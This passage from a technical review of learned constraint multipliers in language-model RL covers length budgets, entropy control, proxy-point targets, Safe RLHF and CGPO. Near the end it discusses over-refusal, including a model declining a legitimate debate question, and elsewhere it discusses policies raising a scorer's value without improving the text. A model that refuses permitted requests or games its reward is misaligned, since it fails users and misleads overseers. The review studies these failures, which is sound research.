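| Proportional control | not tested | 52.2% |
| Proportional-integral control | 58.7% | 54.7% |

Switching from reused to fresh responses raised GRPO's accuracy slightly more than adding the full controller did with reused responses. The controller also showed no gain in a later comparison by Li and colleagues, who proposed a competing method. With a 4-billion-parameter model, EntroPIC averaged 46.6% across three benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 47.2%.

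Petrenko and colleagues use a multiplicative rule with the model's initial entropy as the target. They subtract from each token's advantage a term that grows with the token's log-probability, so that training reinforces rare tokens more. The term's coefficient doubles when entropy is below target and halves when it is above. Once the coefficient becomes small enough, its sign flips, so the rule can lower entropy as well as raise it. After a flip, doubling and halving have to swap, which the published steps omit. Entropy stayed steady in their runs, and the models scored higher than models trained with GRPO.

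Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, keeps entropy in a band by choosing which responses to train on. It discards responses with positive advantages when entropy is below the band, and responses with negative advantages when entropy is above it. Entropy began to fluctuate sharply after 200,000 training samples with a fixed target of 0.5, and performance dropped. By then the model answered most questions correctly, so the steps meant to raise entropy relied on very few wrong responses. Gradually lowering the band from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 kept training stable through 400,000 samples. At that point the model scored 16.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 9.4% for GRPO.

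Papers from mid-2026 continue to vary both the rule and the target. *STARE* (2026) reweights selected tokens only while entropy is below target, and describes the result as "bounded oscillation". *PAEC* (2026) sets a floor at a fraction of the entropy measured in the first steps of the run. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a single entropy level doesn't suit a mixture of tasks, and adjusts advantages according to the entropy of each prompt's group.

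### What carries over to length and tone

Several of these design choices apply to nuisance attributes. A developer can set the target to the reference model's average, as Petrenko and colleagues do with entropy. For an upper limit on length, updating the logarithm of λ would work across reward scales, provided λ starts above zero. An exact target needs a λ that can change sign, which is simpler with an ordinary additive update.

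A capped multiplier can also accumulate errors while the target is out of reach. *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (2026), which learns a temperature for RL outside language modelling, prevents this by allowing only decreases once the temperature reaches its cap. The same rule would suit a length penalty that has reached its maximum.

KL divergence and entropy differ from tone in how they are measured and how their gradients are computed. Both come from the policy's own token probabilities, so every token in a batch contributes to the estimate. They can also be differentiated directly, although computing entropy exactly takes a lot of memory with a large vocabulary. Tone usually gets one score per response, so each token's effect on it has to be estimated by comparing whole responses. The average tone score is also noisier, especially when several responses share a prompt.

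KL and entropy constraints also provide some of their own damping. KL divergence and negative entropy are convex in the policy's probabilities, so the curvature of their penalties grows with the multiplier, and in Platt and Barr's equation this curvature acts as damping. Average length is linear in the probabilities of whole responses, so a length penalty adds no damping, which has to come from a KL term or the controller instead. SAC's success with a plain multiplier update is therefore weak evidence that the same update would be stable for length.

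## Holding response length to a budget

Researchers have tested learned multipliers on response length more than on any other text attribute. Length is easy to count and long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so most of this work trains reasoning models on mathematics problems. Two of the main methods, Leash and LACONIC, limit the average length and learn how much to penalize each token. A third, PALU, minimizes length while preserving accuracy.

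### LACONIC's constraint and its one-sided cost

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximize the share of correct answers subject to E[n] ≤ B, where n is a response's length in tokens and B is the budget. They limit the average, not each response, so that the model can spend more tokens on olympiad problems than on simple arithmetic. After each batch they update the multiplier:

λ ← clip(λ + η(n̄/B − 1), 0, Λ)

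Here n̄ is the batch's average length and Λ is the upper limit on λ. Dividing by B expresses the violation as a fraction of the budget, so an average of 3,000 tokens against a budget of 2,000 counts as 0.5.

The policy trains with GRPO on the reward r − λc, with a cost that applies only above the budget:

c = max(0, n/B − 1)

The ceiling Λ keeps λ from growing so large that a long correct answer scores below a short wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so this can't happen as long as λ is below B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest response that training allows. This bound is 1 for a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, and 1/3 for a budget of 1,000 with the same maximum.

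### Why the linear cost collapsed

The length term in the Lagrangian, n/B − 1, is linear and goes negative when a response is under budget. Liu and colleagues used it to update λ and also tried it for training the policy. On a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens, responses shrank to fewer than 10 tokens and training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. Length also collapsed early on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model, with a budget of 1,500 tokens. Both runs later recovered. The first ended up matching the one-sided version, but the second finished at 47.4% accuracy and 3,281 tokens, compared with 48.3% and 2,119 tokens for the one-sided version.

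Liu and colleagues blame the linear cost's incentive: whenever λ is above zero, it rewards shortening every response, even one that is already within the budget. *Leash* rejects the linear cost for the same reason. But the Lagrangian prescribes this incentive. The limit applies to the average length, so a token saved on an easy question can be used on a hard one, and every token should carry the same penalty.

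Suppose half the questions are easy, half are hard, and the budget is an average of 1,000 tokens per answer. The model uses 800 tokens on easy questions, though 300 would be enough, and 1,700 on hard ones, which need that many. The average is 1,250. Even a small linear penalty on length shortens the easy answers to 300 tokens, which lowers the average to 1,000 with no loss of accuracy.

The one-sided cost penalizes only the hard answers, so λ keeps rising. With a maximum length of 4,000 tokens, λ stops at its ceiling of 1/3. A correct 1,700-token answer still scores 0.77 at that value, so the model keeps writing it and the average stays at 1,250. Without the ceiling, λ would eventually pass 1.43, and the model would score higher by giving up on hard questions. A real network that learns to be brief on hard questions probably becomes briefer on easy ones too, so the one-sided cost should work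 better in practice than in this example.

The linear length penalty alone is unlikely to have caused the collapse. If a model solves a problem with probability p using n tokens, giving a wrong answer immediately scores higher on average only when λ exceeds pB/n, where B is the token budget. For a model with 40% accuracy whose responses are about as long as the budget, that threshold is 0.4. Liu and colleagues used a step size of 0.002 in one of their main runs. With that step size, responses averaging 750 tokens against a budget of 550 raise λ by only about 0.07 in 100 steps.

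GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is a more likely cause. When every answer in a group is wrong, the division turns even a tiny λ into a full-strength push toward the shortest answer, as in the earlier example of an all-correct prompt. The one-sided cost removes this push from any group whose answers are all within the budget. Liu and colleagues changed only the cost, so their experiment doesn't show whether the linear cost would also fail without the division.

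### How much the guarantee is worth

Because LACONIC uses one cost for the policy and another for λ, it no longer solves the stated problem exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that if training converges to a multiplier λ′, LACONIC's average reward is at most λ′C* below that of the best policy within the budget, where C* is that best policy's average one-sided cost.

C* is largest when responses are either empty or at the maximum length, which gives (L_max − B)/L_max. Multiplying this by the ceiling on λ gives the paper's general bound:

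loss ≤ B/L_max

The main experiment uses a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, so the bound is 0.5. The reward is the share of correct answers, so the guarantee would still hold if accuracy were 50 percentage points below the best achievable. In some runs with a budget of 1,500, Liu and colleagues set the ceiling at 0.3, which tightens the bound from 0.375 to 0.19, but this is still far too loose to be useful.

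The bound also shrinks as the budget gets stricter, to 0.25 for a budget of 1,000 tokens, but only because the ceiling on λ falls too. The proof assumes that setting λ to its ceiling always brings the average within the budget, which is false in the two-question example. It also assumes that each policy update finds the best policy for the current λ. Because of these assumptions, the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

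### LACONIC's results

Liu and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with budgets of 2,000 tokens for DeepScaleR and 1,500 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. They cut responses off at 4,000 tokens in training and allowed up to 32,000 in testing. The table gives averages over four benchmarks. ThinkPrune trains models under a hard length cap that tightens in stages.

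| Training method | DeepScaleR accuracy | Tokens | DeepSeek accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% | 5,176 | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 | 43.6% | 4,382 |
| L1 with a maximum | 45.4% | 2,231 | not tested | not tested |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 | 43.9% | 3,015 |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

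LACONIC had the best accuracy of the trained models in both columns, though it beat GRPO by only 0.1 points on DeepSeek. Plain GRPO has no length term, yet it accounts for 62% of LACONIC's reduction in tokens on DeepScaleR and 72% on DeepSeek. The 4,000-token cutoff probably explains this, since a response that is cut off before its final answer receives no reward. The learned multiplier removed a further 29% of GRPO's tokens on DeepScaleR and 40% on DeepSeek.

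On three tests of general knowledge and logic, the DeepScaleR model trained with LACONIC used 44% fewer tokens than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was 31.7%, compared with 32.3% for the GRPO model. Training with LACONIC was also 19% faster because the model generated less text.

Changing the budget changed the length in the right direction, with no other setting adjusted.

| Budget | Accuracy | Average test length | Length on MATH | Length on AIME |
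|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 1,556 | 3,976 |
| 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 | 1,516 | 3,803 |
| 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 | 1,353 | 3,458 |
| 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 | 1,049 | 2,665 |

The dual step size had little effect on final accuracy or length. At a budget of 1,500, step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 all gave accuracies between 47.6% and 48.3% and lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. These figures are only for the final models, so they don't rule out swings during training.

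Liu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps with a budget of 1,000 tokens. In tests, its responses averaged 1,096 tokens and its accuracy was 52.2%. With GRPO alone, responses averaged 2,042 tokens and accuracy was almost three points higher, at 55.0%.

### Adaptive against constant penalties

To test whether λ needs to change during training, Liu and colleagues repeated the 1,000-token DeepScaleR run with three constant values.

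| λ | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Learned | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The learned multiplier beat the two smaller constants on both accuracy and length. The largest constant produced slightly shorter answers but lost 5.5 points of accuracy. No constant between 0.01 and 0.05 was tried, but one would have to do far better than both of those two to match the learned multiplier.

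The learned λ may do better partly because it can fall to zero when the average length is within the budget, which makes those training steps ordinary GRPO. A constant λ of 0.001 subtracts only 0.001 from the reward of a response twice the budget, yet it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points compared with no penalty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards may have amplified this small penalty.

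The *Leash* experiments compare adaptive and constant penalties more directly, for three combinations of model and target. Leash has the same one-sided cost as LACONIC and nearly the same update for λ. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus the penalty, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. A wrong answer already has the lowest possible reward, so the penalty lowers the reward only for correct answers. The researchers used no KL penalty.

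Each constant run kept λ at the adaptive run's starting value, which was 0.1 for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.2 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives average accuracy and length on four sets of competition problems.

| Model and target | Constant λ | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
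| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

In the first two rows, the adaptive version produced shorter responses and was more accurate. In the third, the two versions had nearly the same length and accuracy. That row comes closest to comparing accuracy at equal length, and it shows no benefit from adapting λ.

The researchers tried only one constant per setting, so the results in the first two rows could be due to 0.1 and 0.2 being poor choices. On the 1.5B model, λ rose above 0.1 for part of the run and then fell to nearly zero, so the adaptive run differed from the constant one in the penalty's strength as well as its timing. A constant of 0.2 or 0.3 might have closed some of the gap.

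Results on two benchmarks outside mathematics were mixed. The adaptive version was more accurate for the 1.5B model (21.2% against 20.8%) and at the 8,000-token target (69.3% against 67.5%). At 12,000 tokens the constant version was more accurate (71.2% against 70.4%), although the paper's text attributes the higher score to the adaptive version.

A test on video adds some support for adapting λ. *When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the moment in a video that matches a description. It compared fixed weights on a length reward with Leash's update rule and with a new method, GRAB, which recalculates the weights for every group of responses. Accuracy in the table is the share of queries where the predicted and correct time spans overlapped for at least half of their combined extent. Each figure is an average over three runs.

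| Weight on length | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| Fixed at 1 | 42.9% | 931 |
| Fixed at 4 | 37.8% | 468 |
| Leash's rule | 40.2% | 556 |
| GRAB | 43.4% | 579 |

A straight line between the results for fixed weights of 1 and 4 gives 38.8% at 556 tokens, about 1.4 points below the learned multiplier's result. This comparison is rough because the true curve for fixed weights may lie above the line.

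GRAB did better still, at nearly the same length. Li and colleagues argue that a single multiplier is the problem, since only some groups of responses can get shorter without harm. But their version of Leash's rule divided by each group's standard deviation, so its penalty per token already varied between groups. GRAB also has no length target, so it can't replace a method for reaching a chosen length. Li and colleagues had to tune the budget for Leash's rule to match the length GRAB reached.

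### Under the limit in training, over it in tests

LACONIC and Leash enforce only upper limits on length, and one Leash run ended far below its limit. With a target of 4,000 tokens, the 1.5B model's responses shortened from about 9,000 tokens to below 3,000 during training and settled near 2,000. The multiplier λ peaked around step 150 and took until about step 450 to approach zero.

The slow decline of λ helps explain the overshoot. Leash's dual step size in that run was 0.005, so when responses average half the target, λ falls by only 0.0025 per step. At that rate, a multiplier of 0.5 would take 200 steps to reach zero. Until then, the one-sided cost keeps penalizing every response above 4,000 tokens, even though the average is well below that. Nearly all responses ended up under 4,000 tokens, a much stricter result than an average of 4,000.

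LACONIC stayed closer to its budgets during training. But neither method can hold an exact target, because a one-sided cost treats a 300-token response the same as a 900-token one when the budget is 1,000. Restoring the linear cost and allowing λ to go negative would give the correct incentive whether responses are too long or too short, but the linear cost collapsed in LACONIC's tests. Neither paper tried an exact target. L1 can target an exact length, but it uses a fixed penalty. L3Ms kept length within a range, but during imitation training, not RL.

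In tests, the same models usually exceeded their length budgets. LACONIC's average length was 23% over a budget of 2,000 tokens and 64% over a budget of 1,000. Leash's 1.5B model had a target of 4,000 tokens but averaged 5,873, nearly three times its length at the end of training.

Much of the excess comes from a harder mix of problems in testing. The constraint applies to the average length over the training prompts, while the test average weights four benchmarks equally. With a 2,000-token budget, LACONIC's model averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH but 3,976 on the much harder AIME. Leash's tests used only competition problems.

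LACONIC's longer limit in tests also raises the average length. During training, a response that would have reached 20,000 tokens is cut off at 4,000. If 5% of responses are like that, the test average is 800 tokens higher than the training average even with identical prompts. A longer test limit can't explain Leash's excess, because Leash allowed about 32,000 tokens in both training and tests. Leash used a lower sampling temperature in tests, 0.6 instead of 1.0, which may have changed the lengths.

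A developer who needs a certain average response length in use should therefore measure the constraint on prompts like those users send, with the same length limit. Lowering B to compensate works only roughly, since halving LACONIC's budget reduced the test length by a third.

### PALU: as short as accuracy allows

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, reverse the roles of reward and length. Their method, PALU, minimizes a length budget L subject to a floor on accuracy, R ≥ 0.8. The Lagrangian to minimize is

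L + μ(0.8 − R),

where μ is the number of tokens that one unit of accuracy is worth. Dividing by μ and changing the sign shows that this is the same trade-off as before, with 1/μ as the price of a token. The difference is which quantity the developer fixes. With PALU, the developer chooses the accuracy and accepts whatever length results.

In practice PALU doesn't learn μ. Gao and colleagues consider gradual multiplier updates too slow and too sensitive to learning rates, so they replace them with a switch. Each question has its own budget L, at which generation stops. The budget shrinks if at least 80% of the responses to the question were correct in the previous pass through the data, which means at least seven of the eight responses. Otherwise the budget goes back to the maximum of 16,000 tokens.

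The size of each reduction depends on how much the lengths of correct responses vary. In the main experiment, it is the gap between the longest length and the median. Suppose a model gives eight correct responses to a question, with lengths of 3,000, 4,000 and so on up to 10,000 tokens. The median is 6,500, so the budget drops by 3,500, from 16,000 to 12,500. If the model doesn't change, the next budget is 9,000, which cuts off one response. The budget then drops to 6,000, which cuts off four, and afterward returns to 16,000.

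The budget for a question can therefore jump up and down indefinitely, much like CRPO's switching between objectives. The model's response lengths change more smoothly, because it learns only gradually from the responses that get cut off. Questions the model usually fails keep the full budget, so PALU doesn't directly push the model to shorten its responses to the hardest problems.

After 20 passes through 12,000 mathematics problems with PALU, the response length of DeepSeek's 1.5B model on five benchmarks fell from 10,280 tokens to 3,537, and its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. L1 with a maximum length produced slightly shorter responses, at 3,215 tokens, but its accuracy was 48.5%. The comparison does not include GRPO alone on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain came from PALU rather than from RL itself.

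Gao and colleagues also trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, logic and science questions. PALU shortened responses in all three subjects. Two methods built around a fixed length of 8,000 tokens did not shorten the 1.5B model's science answers, which already averaged about 6,500. With an accuracy floor, developers don't have to guess a suitable length for each subject, but they can't use it to target a particular length.

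### Budgets for agents

Outside mathematics, researchers have used learned multipliers to limit the actions of *agents*, models that carry out a task over many turns. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter coding model using PPO, with two multipliers to limit the number of clarifying questions and the number of turns.

Lamb and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of budget rewards. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes requests by writing code that operates simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. The budgets limited tokens, turns or app calls. At every turn, the prompt included the total budget and the amount left.

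Their constraint, unlike LACONIC's, limits the share of attempts that exceed each budget used in training, with a separate multiplier for each budget. Under a single limit on average use, an agent could exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying well under loose ones.

The table shows how far several rewards fell short of the best method at each budget, averaged over eight experiments. The measure is the percentage of tasks the agent solved within budget.

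| Reward | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|
| Learned penalty for overspending, plus a fixed penalty that grows with the excess | 2.9 |
| No reward for any attempt over budget | 3.3 |
| Fixed penalty from the first action | 3.8 |
| Learned penalty for overspending | 7.5 |
| Attempts cut off at the budget during training | 7.6 |
| Fixed penalty that grows with the excess | 14.0 |

The learned penalty was mediocre by itself but performed best when combined with a fixed penalty on excess length, which was the worst method by itself. There is no comparison with the same combination using a constant in place of the learned penalty, so we can't tell whether learning the penalty helped or whether any penalty for exceeding the budget would have worked as well.

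Withholding the reward from attempts over budget did almost as well and needs no multiplier. That rule has an advantage in this test because it rewards exactly what the table measures. The learned penalty aims instead to keep the share of attempts that exceed the budget below a stated level. Most of the comparisons also used a single training run, and Lamb and colleagues say that their additional runs don't reliably rank the leading methods.

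### Penalties in laboratories' own models

In published reports, laboratories describe using simpler rules for their own models. According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot trained a separate version of Kimi K3 for each effort level, with a reward that drops by a fixed amount when the model exceeds its budget. It then distilled the versions into one model. DeepSeek used a fixed linear penalty for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Naver adopted L1's fixed rewards, as described earlier.

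The length penalty in *Apriel-Reasoner* varies with the difficulty of the problem. It applies only in a buffer zone just below the maximum length. For correct answers, the paper multiplies the penalty by s^γ, where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time gets a quarter of the usual penalty. Wrong answers get a fixed share of the penalty, and responses that hit the maximum length get the full penalty.

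*APR* (2026) argues that rules based on solve rates or overall accuracy can't distinguish redundant passages from necessary ones, so they may remove steps that the model needs. The same objection applies to a learned λ, which sets how heavily length is penalized, while the model must still learn through RL which tokens are unnecessary.

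## Holding reward-model scores and harmfulness at thresholds

A program can count the tokens in a response, but scoring how helpful or harmful the response is takes another model. A learned multiplier can hold that score at a target, as it does with length. The target is harder to choose, because a score of 0.48 or −3 has no everyday meaning. A policy optimized strongly enough for the score also learns to raise it without improving the text.

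### Proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues ran an early test of exact targets in 2023. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using about 35,000 training examples from DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations. They used two rewards, METEOR and an intent score. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote, with credit for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns the model's line the same purpose as the person's, such as asking or informing, and 0 otherwise.

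The researchers approximated true quality with a separate evaluation score, which averaged three measures of overlap with the person's line and three measures of length and variety. When they trained on METEOR alone or intent alone, with no KL penalty, this score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the evaluation score peaks the *proxy point*.

The two rewards are correlated, so the best value of one depends on the value of the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore pooled measurements from ten runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards. They used the surface's highest point as the targets, which were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. In a later comparison, these joint targets worked better than proxy points found for each reward separately.

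The researchers chose evaluation measures that would fall if either reward went too high, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether a constraint can stop a policy at a known peak in those measures, but provides little evidence about whether people would like the results. All the methods produced weak dialogue. For example, one model replied "What's wrong with your food?" to a doctor who had offered to examine a patient.

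### A floor, a ceiling and an exact target

| Method | What training maximizes | Requirement for each score |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | At least the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Exactly the proxy point |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the two scores | At most the proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to the proxy points, with fixed weights | None |

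μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the usual roles. The scores become constraints, and the reward is the negative KL divergence, so the policy changes only as much as it must to reach the targets.

Noise made the multipliers unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues squashed them into a fixed range. For ξ-PPO, each score gets a weight w = tanh(−λ), which lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when λ is negative, as it becomes after a score has been below target. With separate advantages for closeness to the reference model and for the two scores, the policy trains on

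(2 − w₁ − w₂)·A_KL + w₁·A₁ + w₂·A₂.

If both scores stay far below target, their weights approach 1 and the KL term's weight approaches 0. If both stay far above, their weights approach −1 and the KL term's weight approaches 4. For floors and ceilings, a logistic function keeps each score's weight between 0 and 1.

Squashing limits the size of the updates but makes extreme weights slow to change. The gradient for λ passes through tanh, whose slope is 1 − w², so the same violation moves λ about ten times more slowly at w = 0.95 than at w = 0. The researchers also found that momentum kept weights high for too long after a score reached its target, so they used a momentum of only 0.1. This finding agrees with Sohrabi and colleagues' analysis of why momentum destabilizes multipliers.

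They also measured constraint violations by adding up the rewards each response actually received, instead of using a value function's predictions of each score. Those predictions are poor early in training and can make a constraint look satisfied when it isn't.

### Results at and around the proxy points

Over five runs per method, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. ξ-PPO roughly hit both targets. μ-PPO met both floors but kept raising the intent score past its proxy point, which may explain why it finished slightly lower. Ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT did worse, although each used the best fixed weights from ten preliminary runs, the same number used to find the proxy points.

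All-PPO kept both scores under their ceilings but was unstable. In one run, the multipliers and scores swung widely throughout training. Moskovitz and colleagues say that such swings are worse when the threshold is in the middle of a score's range, and that averaging over runs can hide them. So ξ-PPO's smooth average doesn't prove that every run stayed on target.

All-PPO's objective probably contributed to its instability. The reward pushes each score up while the multiplier pushes it down. Near the ceiling the two almost cancel, so a small error in λ reverses the direction of training. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO instead maximize negative KL divergence, whose curvature provides damping.

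The targets had to be fairly accurate. With both set 10% too low, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. With both set 10% too high, the KL term did not constrain the policy, and the scores rose past the point where they were useful. The formula above predicts this, because the KL weight goes to zero when both scores stay below target.

Moskovitz and colleagues also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three runs each. ξ-PPO's evaluation score was steadier than PPO's. PPO's fixed weights had been tuned for 128,000 steps and kept pushing the scores after that, while ξ-PPO's weights could fall or change sign once the scores reached their targets.

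### Searching for thresholds during a run

Finding the proxy points took ten runs, which cancels much of the advantage over tuning fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried changing the thresholds within a single run, using the Nelder–Mead method, a search that needs no gradients. For two thresholds, it works with three candidate pairs, which form a triangle:

1. Train with ξ-PPO toward each pair and measure the evaluation score there.
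2. Replace the worst pair with its reflection on the far side of the other two.
3. If the reflected pair is the best so far, try going further in that direction.
4. If it is no improvement, try a pair closer to the centre, and shrink the triangle if that fails too.

The starting triangle had to be close to the untrained model's own scores. Otherwise the search proposed pairs that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Each pair also got at most an eighth of the total training steps, so the run didn't spend most of its time on unreachable targets.

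The search performed well in one run of 256,000 steps, while the other methods needed about 1.4 million, including preliminary runs. One search stopped at a local peak, and another found the global peak. The researchers caution that the range of reachable pairs was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair.

Every version of the method needs some access to true quality. If human raters provide it, the developer would have to pause training periodically to collect ratings. Holding length or formatting at the reference model's average doesn't require searching for a target, because the developer already knows it.

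### Safe RLHF

Most later work constrains harmfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined constrained RL with human feedback by having annotators judge separately which response was more helpful and which was more harmful. Annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference.

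The helpfulness answers train the reward model, and the harmfulness answers train a *cost model*. A model trained only on comparisons has no meaningful zero, since adding 5 to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model on the safety labels, so that a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless. The logistic function of the cost estimates the probability of harm, which is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 5% at −3. A cost threshold can therefore be read as an estimated probability of harm, while METEOR and intent targets have no comparable interpretation.

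The original aim was to keep the cost of every response at or below zero. Because RL can't easily guarantee that, the researchers constrained the average cost instead. They update the multiplier by

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(C̄ − b),

where C̄ is a moving average of the cost, b is the limit and α is the dual step size. The extra factor of λ makes this rule behave differently from the adaptive KL coefficient, which also changes by percentages. At α = 0.04 and a constant violation of 1, λ takes 13 updates to go from 1 to 2 and only 7 more to reach 4. Starting from 0.1, it needs about 125 updates to double. After a long safe period the penalty is therefore slow to return, while a large penalty can grow very quickly.

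Dai and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do. They add half the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so the terms combine to

(r − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)·KL.

A rising multiplier shrinks the weight on the reward but leaves the KL coefficient at β/2, so it keeps the policy closer to the reference model as well as penalizing harm.

### Three rounds of training

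The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and ran three rounds of training. In each round, they collected new comparisons, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the policy with PPO. From the second round, they added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the latest model. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

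On a set of evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.1% of Alpaca's responses harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Under the Elo formula, it would be preferred to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

These results come from the whole process, so the learned multiplier can account for only part of them. To isolate its effect, Dai and colleagues also trained with the fixed combination r − νC, using weights ν of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but sacrificed harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. The middle weights, 1 and 2, gave more balanced results but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

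This is decent evidence for changing the weight during training, since the seven constants cover a wide range. But the formulas also differ in that the fixed combination, as written, isn't divided by 1 + ν, so a high weight makes the KL penalty relatively weak, whereas a high λ in Safe RLHF makes it relatively strong. The win rates also don't show how closely each method kept the average cost to a chosen limit. Pandit and colleagues later used the same PPO setup to test their fixed penalty on violations.

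The cost model's errors limit what any of these methods can achieve. Its accuracy at separating safe from harmful responses was 95.6% in the first round but about 85% in the next two. The same average cost of −3 can therefore correspond to different amounts of actual harm in different rounds, particularly since each round had a new cost model.

### Oscillation in image-and-text models

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the method to models that answer questions about images. The researchers capped λ because plain multiplier updates could make the model collapse. At the start of training, the model exceeded the cost limit, and λ quickly rose to the cap and stayed there. Then λ, reward and cost oscillated, with the cost near its limit. Finally, reward and cost settled while λ fell to zero.

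That result shows that the policy satisfied an upper limit, but it is weak evidence about keeping the cost at an exact target, because a multiplier of zero doesn't hold the cost at any particular level.

The table gives win rates against each original model, with GPT-4o as the judge, averaged over the paper's five benchmarks. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
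| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

On one benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 reached a 95.7% safety win rate when trained with PPO only for safety, compared with 57.9% under the constraint. A limit is meant to have this effect, because training can concentrate on helpfulness once harmfulness is low enough.

On Qwen2-VL, Ji and colleagues also compared learned multipliers with fixed ones set to the same starting values. The fixed weights gave good results only in a narrow range, and extreme values produced gibberish. With learned multipliers, both win rates stayed around 70% whatever the starting value.

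The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly, while the cost model ranked 54.5% correctly, barely better than guessing. With 30,000, the reward model reached 86.3% and the cost model 80.4%. A developer who constrains a subtle attribute such as tone may face the same problem, and a controller can't correct for a scorer that is close to random.

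### Over-refusal and pass-or-fail judges

The easiest way to lower a harmfulness score is to refuse. One of Dai and colleagues' examples suggests some over-refusal. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model answered, which they count as a successful attack. The third-round model declined and argued for accessible education instead. A student preparing for a debate could reasonably ask that question. The evaluation centred on safety prompts, so it doesn't show how often the final model refused harmless requests.

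The safety scale can reduce the incentive to refuse. In Ji and colleagues' data, it runs from −3 to 3. A plain refusal scores 0 or 1, while a response that warns the user and explains the risk scores 2 or 3.

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) at Meta introduced constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), which treats unnecessary refusal as a separate constraint. They tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Judges, some of them programs and some language models, pass or fail each response. For ordinary chat, the judges check for unnecessary refusals and factual errors. For mathematics and code, they check whether the answer is correct.

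CGPO has no multiplier. In its policy-gradient version, the reward is

σ(r(y) − r(baseline response)) if y passes every judge, and 0 if it fails any.

The first line estimates the probability that y is better than a stored baseline answer to the same prompt, which puts scores from different prompts on the same scale. Another factor shrinks the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model, and this factor reaches zero at a set limit. Training then subtracts the batch average, so failed responses become less likely.

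The penalty for failing is thus the reward the response would otherwise have earned, so a response that would have scored 0.9 loses more than one that would have scored 0.1. The method accumulates no violation and has nothing to overshoot, but it can't hold an average at an intermediate level. For example, it can require every response to have fewer than 300 words, but it can't hold the share of responses with bullet points at 20%.

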